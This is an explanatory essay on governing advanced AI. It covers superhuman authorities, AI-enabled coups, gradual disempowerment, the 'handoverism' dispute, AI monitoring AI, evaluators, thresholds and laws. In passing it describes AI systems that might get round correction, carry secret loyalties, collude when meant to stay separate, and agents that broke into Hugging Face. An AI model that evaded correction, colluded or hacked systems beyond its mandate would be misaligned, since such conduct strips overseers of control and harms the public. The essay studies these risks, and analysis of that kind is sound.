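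Norms are at risk because many rely on facts about people that AI could change. Consent is the main example. It distinguishes surgery from assault and a sale from a theft, because the law presumes that adults can resist a bad offer. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal unless that person had similarly powerful AI to help them. A signature would then be poor evidence of consent, and adults might need the kind of legal protection children now have. Nothing like this exists yet. Even the AI that beat expert persuaders in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by only about 13 points out of 100.

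Elections would have a similar weakness if AI systems could vote, which no country allows. A digital voter could copy itself many times before polling day, and the copies would probably vote alike. A democracy would have to deny votes to beings equivalent to people, limit the creation of new ones, or let the rich buy elections by paying for copies. Bostrom and colleagues mention a version of the first option in which a voter that copies itself must share its vote with the copy.

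They also doubt that the usual arguments for political participation would all still hold. Voting gives governments information and makes them take account of many interests, but a superintelligent system might learn what people want by observing them. Elections also let voters dismiss a government without proving that it did anything wrong, and a system that predicted everyone's wishes perfectly would still not give them that power.

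### Six tests for an authority nobody can follow

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume, without stating it, that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability. The philosopher John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess and accept the reasons behind it. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if they can effectively contest what the powerful do. Joseph Raz allows that people may obey an authority whose reasoning they don't follow, but only if they can judge its record. All three assume that people can understand a good deal about whoever governs them.

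Rost tests the assumption on a hypothetical case in which a superhuman system holds one limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. A constitution defines the role, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. The system sincerely tries to do its job, so hostility cannot explain any failure.

He applies six tests after trying each on an existing institution. He uses central banks only to illustrate accountability, but they can illustrate all six.

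| Test | Requirement | A central bank | A superhuman authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Outside economists can follow and dispute its reasoning | People might not follow its reasoning even with full access |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | It publishes minutes, answers to legislators and can lose its leaders | Overseers can't judge its explanations, and there is no official to replace |
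| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Legislators can change its mandate | It might be able to get round any correction |
| Non-domination | Nobody is at its mercy, however well it behaves | Other institutions have the ability to contest and overrule it | It could interfere at will, even if it never did |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Its job is mostly prices and banking | It would do nearly everything better, so its mandate would tend to grow |
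| Resilience | Society copes if it fails | The treasury and other regulators keep working | One failure could affect everything that depends on it |

Central banks do well on accountability because their overseers have several separate ways to check them. Even if a bank is secretive about its reasoning, legislators can question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and choose someone else next time. If three independent checks each missed one abuse in five, only one in 125 would escape all three, but if they all missed the same abuses, one in five would escape. Rost expects the checks on a superhuman authority to fail together because each requires overseers who can judge the authority's work for themselves.

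Cincinnatus has been cited as an example of a ruler who accepted correction. The Romans made him dictator in 458 BC for at most six months, and according to tradition he dealt with the emergency in sixteen days and resigned. Roman dictators lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. A superhuman authority would accept correction only if it wanted to, if its design left it no way to avoid correction, or if it was too weak to resist. An authority that weak would not be superhuman, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee either of the other two conditions.

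Rost calls the failures of accountability and corrigibility contingent, because better technical tools for understanding and restraining AI systems might fix them. He calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, meaning they would occur in any system that fits his description.

Better institutions might still solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience. An AI authority's powers would tend to grow, because legislators who saw it succeed at one job would be tempted to give it another, a crisis would push it beyond its mandate, and the limits of that mandate would be vague. The European Union's defence against such growth is weak. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law is unnecessary, and in 2012 twelve of them objected to a law on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The European Commission withdrew the proposal,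 but it said the reason was a lack of support among governments, and it could legally have gone ahead. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce clearer limits on an AI authority, and that several systems could check one another so that society didn't depend on one.

He thinks legitimacy will need new theory, and ending secrecy would not be enough. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, although its maker kept its workings secret. The court required warnings and would not let the score determine a sentence. The company could have removed much of the difficulty by publishing its method, but publishing a superhuman system's reasoning would not help if no human could follow it. Judging the system by its results would also be hard, because it could influence the measures of its success, and perhaps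 only the system could assess whether those measures reflected what people value.

On Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, someone at the mercy of a kind master is still unfree, since the master could stop being kind at any time. The usual remedy for a dominating institution is to narrow its mandate or replace its officials, but neither removes the cause when the domination comes from a gap in ability. Non-domination therefore needs new theory, because existing theory also does not explain how people could contest decisions they can't evaluate.

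Rost tests a system he has defined as beyond human judgement, which might seem to rig the result. He fairly answers that not everything fails the tests, since existing institutions get mixed results, but his verdict on AI still depends on how far he assumes the system surpasses people. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained in *2023*, an essay he published in 2026, that people who work on AI safety too readily assume that superintelligence could "do anything". No citizen understands the whole of a modern state, but people supervise it through other organisations such as courts and audit offices. Rost's imaginary system outmatches all of those too, but some of them might still be able to supervise a weaker one.

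### Power without cooperation

A superhuman system that always obeyed its owner would create a different danger, because it could replace people who can refuse orders. Rulers have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and *Liberty by Design* (2025), an online book about democracy and AI, calls the restraints this creates implicit guardrails. Employees may refuse an illegal order or make it public, soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd, and an institution stops working if enough people leave. Automating their work would remove these restraints even if the constitution stayed the same.

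Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has sometimes decided who governs. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. But in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, the Chinese government imprisoned him and found commanders who would obey. *Liberty by Design* is therefore too confident in claiming that most soldiers would never fire on civilians. Even so, a ruler who relies on soldiers risks their refusal, and obedient machines would remove that risk.

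Illegal schemes are also easier to hide when fewer people take part. If each person involved independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that nobody does is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of people. With 1,000 people, it is about 1 in 23,000. With 20 people and a large staff of AI agents that never expose the scheme, it is 82 per cent. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of people matters.

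In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a small group could exploit automation. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty that its users fail to detect. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy or hacking. Secret loyalties differ most from earlier coups, because a single act of tampering could affect every copy of a model, including those in the armed forces.

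People could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that states and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this incentive would weaken as AI replaced them. Oil states are a rough precedent, because governments that rely on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and tend to be less democratic, though political scientists disagree about how much of this oil explains. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This lends some support to the advice in *Liberty by Design* that countries strengthen checks on power before they automate, while citizens can still insist on it.

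Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect automated security and surveillance to help regimes survive without support from the public or wider elites. The regime's members could then keep more of the country's wealth and control citizens more closely. Most people, whatever their politics, have a reason to oppose this. They would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none, although both options average one life.

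Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and developers could try to preserve this check by training the AI systems that replace them to refuse such orders too. However, copies of the same model will probably all make the same judgement, rather than deciding individually as soldiers do, so whoever trains the model largely decides for all of them in advance.

A developer can also refuse, as Anthropic did in early 2026. Its contract with the American defence department restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (2026) that Anthropic would not give up these limits, so the department dropped it as a contractor and designated Claude a supply-chain risk. A government can punish or replace one company far more easily than thousands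 of soldiers. Critics could also object that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to defend a country.

### A few people, AI systems or nobody

If most people lost control of their future, control could pass to a few people whose AI systems obeyed them, or to the AI systems themselves. It's also possible that nobody would have control, if competition forced companies and governments to give up decisions that each would have preferred to keep.

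In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website, Ball describes how competition could lead companies to hand control to AI. He now works at OpenAI, but the essay gives his own views, not the company's. Suppose a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI assistants. Human managers would then only slow the company down, so its owners and those of its rivals would have a strong reason to stop interfering. Over time the economy might serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball does not predict who would gain. A small group might end up with extraordinary wealth and power, or everyone might lose influence together.

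A remedy for one of these outcomes can make another more likely. Dividing control of AI among many companies would make it harder for a few people to seize power, but it could also intensify the competition that Ball fears. A single authority could restrain that competition, but whoever ran it would have the power that dividing control was meant to prevent. Ball's own proposals have this problem. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, the Harvard Salient's critical account of the Harvard lecture behind his essay, reports that he suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It objects that this would create a monopoly that harms everyone else.

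It may also be hard to tell when people have lost control. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes a decision handoff, in which AI systems make the decisions, from a trust handoff, in which the systems could overpower people and people have to trust them not to. Politicians might still sign every order after AI had spread through the armed forces and taken over AI research, but they would no longer be able to enforce those orders against the systems. Kokotajlo thinks companies and politicians could plausibly take this risk without good evidence that the systems were loyal. He adds that things might still turn out well, though that may not be likely.

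### The dispute over "handoverism"

Ball uses "silent consensus" to mean the belief that human primacy will end. He finds this belief common in the technology industry, though people rarely state it. In November 2026 critics were calling it "handoverism", and AI companies quarrelled over it publicly.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all future "agency and control and voice" was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later the news site Axios cited unnamed sources who described a view they said was common inside Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises that view as a consensus among some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei that people will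 and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains Claude to preserve human control.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Even if autocrats did decide faster or better, which he doubts, he would not trade self-determination for efficiency. He thinks AI should often do a job from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but he distinguishes this from governing people. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human agency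 while selling much the same automation.

His earlier remarks are harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would "be the leaders" and order people around. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The 2024 remark was a prediction, not an endorsement, and the later one could refer to jobs such as driving. But some jobs also involve governing. If an AI system rules on benefit claims, its thousands of decisions together amount to policy.

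Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a democratic process would have begun by asking whether to build such a technology at all. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Amodei had told CBS in September that he might support joint oversight by democratically elected governments, but that it would take years to arrange. Such oversight would give voters some say over how companies use AI, but only after the companies had built it.

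Zvi Mowshowitz has collected the positions of other staff at the two companies. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, rejected the consensus Ball describes. Boaz Barak, of OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, but expects them to lose control quickly on the present path. His approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says he does not know a good way to set one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

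None of these executives publicly defends government by AI, and outsiders can't check what they privately want. They also compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market only a week before Amodei's reply. Roon's remark raises the question of whether even a company that wanted to keep people in charge could do so and remain competitive. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge. The only acceptable alternative he knows of to handing over control is not building superintelligence.

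### Could AI keep AI in check?

People who can't judge a superhuman system by themselves could use AI to help them. *Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to oversee automated governments, with people still in charge. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent to a deal might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser or an "AI guardian" approved it. People already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Defendants who know no law can still get a fair trial, because their lawyers work for them, other lawyers can recognise bad work, and a professional body can expel dishonest lawyers.

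AI advisers would need similar safeguards. A parliament could not count on the loyalty of an adviser rented from the company it was investigating, and an adviser based on last year's model might be outmatched. Somebody would also have to check the adviser. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei warned that people may be unable to trust an AI system's work on alignment, and the same doubt would apply to its advice on whether another system was safe.

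Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm a finished sudoku in a minute or two, and volunteers checked the Riemann proof in about a day. Rost notes in passing that weaker supervisors can already partly oversee stronger AI models. But most political decisions lack the definite test that a proof or a sudoku has. A statistics office can measure whether inflation hit its target, but nobody can measure what would have happened under a different interest rate. Rost suggests limiting an AI authority to work that people can judge by its results.

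The volume of decisions would be a problem even if each one were easy to check. If one decision in 10,000 is harmful, inspectors would have to review about 30,000 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful decision. Software could do most of that work, but inspectors would then have to know whether to trust it.

Rost and Kokotajlo both raise the possibility that AI systems could watch one another, much as branches of government do. This would work only if the systems stayed separate. OpenAI's agents did not stay separate in July, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Systems with different developers, training and owners would probably find it harder to cooperate, but nobody has shown that this would hold for much more capable systems.

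A balance among the powerful does not always protect the weak. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. AI systems that held one another in check might also settle their differences in ways that harmed people, unless people still controlled something the systems needed.

*three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should keep their own institutions while AI systems make decisions, because those systems might one day hand the decisions back. Officials who never decide anything lose the skill, so keeping the buildings and titles would not be enough. Airlines have a smaller version of this problem because autopilots do most of the flying, and they make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. A parliament or central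 bank that relied on AI would have to go further and make some real decisions without it, including some that the AI would have made better.

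## What can companies and national governments do?

People who write rules for AI don't know what next year's models will be able to do. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A rule can still keep up if the duties it imposes depend on what a model can do, or if someone has the standing job of examining models and deciding how to respond. Either way, someone must have the information and the power to tell a developer to stop, and must use them in time.

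### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company would add security protections if tests showed that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. The policy works the same way whether models reach that level in one year or five.

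OpenAI's 2025 framework rates models on a scale with two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. Only a small group of testers got access to its full hacking ability, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

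The threshold made a difference, since OpenAI tightened its controls while it was still unsure. But OpenAI also defined the level, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough. The Critical rating came seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Outsiders have struggled to check AI companies' safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined GPT-5.5 in the spring. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

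A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model at the third level without publishing the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

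The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the commitment no longer applies when the race is close, which is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic has since paused some work voluntarily.

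### Evaluators on the inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works within a developer for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. Unlike someone testing a finished product, they can change their questions as the models change. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

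Agreeing on terms was harder. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

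On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

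A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their different jobs. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

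Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions under which outsiders assess a company's models. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and received. OpenAI can redact non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the most advanced models. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access, though it hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

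Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo has four months for its assessment, but that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots" and complains that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

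Employees also have to feel free to raise concerns. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, researchers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to speak up.

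Payment is a further problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

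None of these evaluators can halt a training run or a release. Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. Otherwise, an evaluator's main power is publicity. For example, METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation.

Good access also can't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings where researchers obtained them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel adds that testing becomes less accurate as it moves from single models to groups of agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face.

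### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission unusually strong powers over developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from them, test the models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents.

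Parts of the Act, however, have been delayed. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. An amending law that came into force six days before the deadline postponed these duties to December 2027, so job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for protection. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, the new date is August 2028.

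New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. The largest fine, for repeated violations, is $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and much less for the biggest. The law therefore relies mainly on making information public.

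Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in January 2028. By then, AI systems will probably be far more capable than when the governor signed the bill, so auditors will need the freedom to choose new tests.

A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with the law, separate from the policy it uses to govern itself. He worries that any developer could likewise treat a legally required risk report as a formality.

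California legislators introduced two other bills in 2025 to regulate those who audit or certify AI. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would limit their ties to the companies they audit. It would also give the public a way to report misconduct. Under SB 813, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and could withdraw that approval. The original version of the bill let developers cite certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage.

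One advantage of state laws is that one state can try something while the others watch. Developers would prefer a single set of rules, and in 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI but offered no federal law in return. Amodei, who opposed that attempt, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says nobody should rely solely on self-regulation by large technology companies.

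### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The accord is one page long. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and involve their boards. They also said they would work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence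 Force*. The accord sets no penalty for breaking these commitments, and Trump described it as self-policing.

A company's public promise about AI may have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken public promises, for instance about privacy, as consumer deception, and it could try the same argument for promises about AI. But the FTC would have to prove that a company broke a promise that leaves terms such as "independent" largely undefined.

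The accord has also given companies a lower standard to point to. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord. But he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access, and reads the omission as a retreat.

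On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Trump's announcement tasked it with coordinating federal work to keep America's lead in AI and with protecting Americans' interests, but gave it no power to inspect a developer or block a model.

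At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the group had also agreed on how to ensure that companies carry out the accord. It has 120 days to report, until around 1 February 2027. Its recommendations would then need an executive order or a law to take effect.

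### Rules designed to keep up

Most proposals for more adaptable regulation combine a few basic designs, which differ in who has to know what and in what happens if nobody acts.

| Design | Who has the information | Who can say stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds an agency can revise | The agency, if developers must report to it | The agency, if the law lets it | Months to change a threshold |
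| Licence before training | The developer, which has to convince the agency | The agency, by refusing the licence | At once, because training cannot begin without it |
| Private auditors under public supervision | The auditor | Usually an agency acting on the audit | Weeks or months |
| Liability and insurance | Victims, once a court orders disclosure, and insurers who insist on it | A judge, or an insurer who refuses cover | Days for an emergency order, years for damages |
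| Permission that expires | The developer, which has to justify renewal | The agency or legislature, by not renewing | On a date fixed in advance |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a model's capabilities two years later with about a ninth of the computing, which could put the new model below the threshold. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more unremarkable models will exceed it. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, although the European Parliament and national governments have at least three months to object. In California, by contrast, a state department reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

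Licensing would let an agency intervene before a dangerous model exists. Amodei (2026) now asks for something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whose principles for legislation include risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally. Hot Air's summary of the plan, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), notes that the government could then block training or internal use as well as release. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a licence would have to depend on the developer's security, its monitoring and the quality of its forecasts, with another check once the model had capabilities to test.

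Whether a developer can release a model without government approval matters as much as whether the model is tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Delays at the agency would then leave the public unprotected. If developers needed a licence to release a model, delays would instead cost them money and give them a reason to lobby for more inspectors.

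An inspection agency would not need many inspectors. Suppose that five developers each finish a frontier model every three months, and that each model needs an examination as long as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. Five teams could handle the resulting 20 × 11 = 220 team-weeks of work a year. If each team had six people, like METR's group at Anthropic, the agency would need 30 specialists. Developers could pay for them many times over, though recruiting them would be harder. Each examination would also take up most of the three months before the developer's next model.

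Private auditors could supply people whom governments cannot hire, but they may be lenient with the companies that pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules would go further in one respect, by rating evaluators and assigning them to developers so that developers could not choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team might be both faster and more independent than a new auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier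 developers.

Liability adapts without new legislation, and lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal records. California sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can now order OpenAI to hand over evidence that METR and Redwood never saw. Amodei wants regulation to leave liability intact, so that obeying an AI law would not protect a company from being sued. The original SB 813 took the opposite approach, offering companies legal protection to encourage them to seek certification.

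Damages stop deterring a company when the harm exceeds what it can pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID would cost the United States $16 trillion, more than ten times Anthropic's valuation when it listed its shares. Governments could require developers to carry insurance, and insurers would then want to inspect them. But insurers have no record of AI disasters on which to base premiums. A fair annual premium for covering a $1 trillion loss is $1 billion if the chance of that loss is 1 in 1,000 a year, but $10 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000, and experts' estimates differ by at least that much.

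Expiry dates force legislators to review a law, but they can also remove a rule that still works. The American programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants' defences against terrorism lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it, and inspectors lost their authority. It is safer to put the expiry date on a permission, as with the East India Company's charter, because if legislators fail to act, the activity stops instead of the supervision. This would work better for a licence to train new models than for permission to run a model that hospitals and banks already depend on.

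### Capture, cost and concentration

Regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate, and in AI the companies are helping to design the regulation. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed slowing it. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that the outside evaluators belong to the same small movement as Anthropic and share funders and long personal ties with it, so compulsory evaluation would give Anthropic's friends control of the industry.

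The field of AI evaluation is small, and the worry about evaluators' ties to developers is fair. But METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, for instance over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own warning threshold. A law could reduce the danger by having an agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. The agency would still have to draw on much the same people until more had trained.

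Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that when rules are made for companies with many lawyers, those companies end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. The laws passed so far mostly avoid this. Under the RAISE Act, for example, a start-up has no obligations until its revenue passes $500 million. Requiring a licence before training could be a heavier burden. A new company with no revenue might need a licence to train an ambitious model, just as Google would, and it would be spending its investors' money while it waited.

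Le Pogam also complains, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control the off switch. This complaint is harder to answer than his other one. In its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the American government could drop the company as a contractor and designate it a supply-chain risk. If it could also have refused to license Anthropic's next model, its threat would have been much stronger, and it might have cited safety as the reason.

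Courts are the usual protection against such abuse, but they are slow. A law could let the agency halt a model at once, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. The order would lapse after a few weeks unless a judge saw the evidence in private and extended it. The judge would need technical advisers who worked for neither the agency nor the developer.

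## What international bodies and agreements have been proposed?

A national agency can stop a training run only where its country's law applies. A developer elsewhere could carry on, and a superhuman system built in one country would affect all the others. Proposals for international arrangements range from a shared scientific report to a standing threat of sabotage. By early December 2026, the United Nations had a panel that publishes findings, and the United States and China had agreed to set up an emergency channel, but no international body could inspect a developer or stop a training run.

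### Pooling knowledge

Governments accept scientific panels more easily than inspectors, because a report doesn't oblige them to act. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has reviewed climate research since 1988 without telling governments which policies to adopt.

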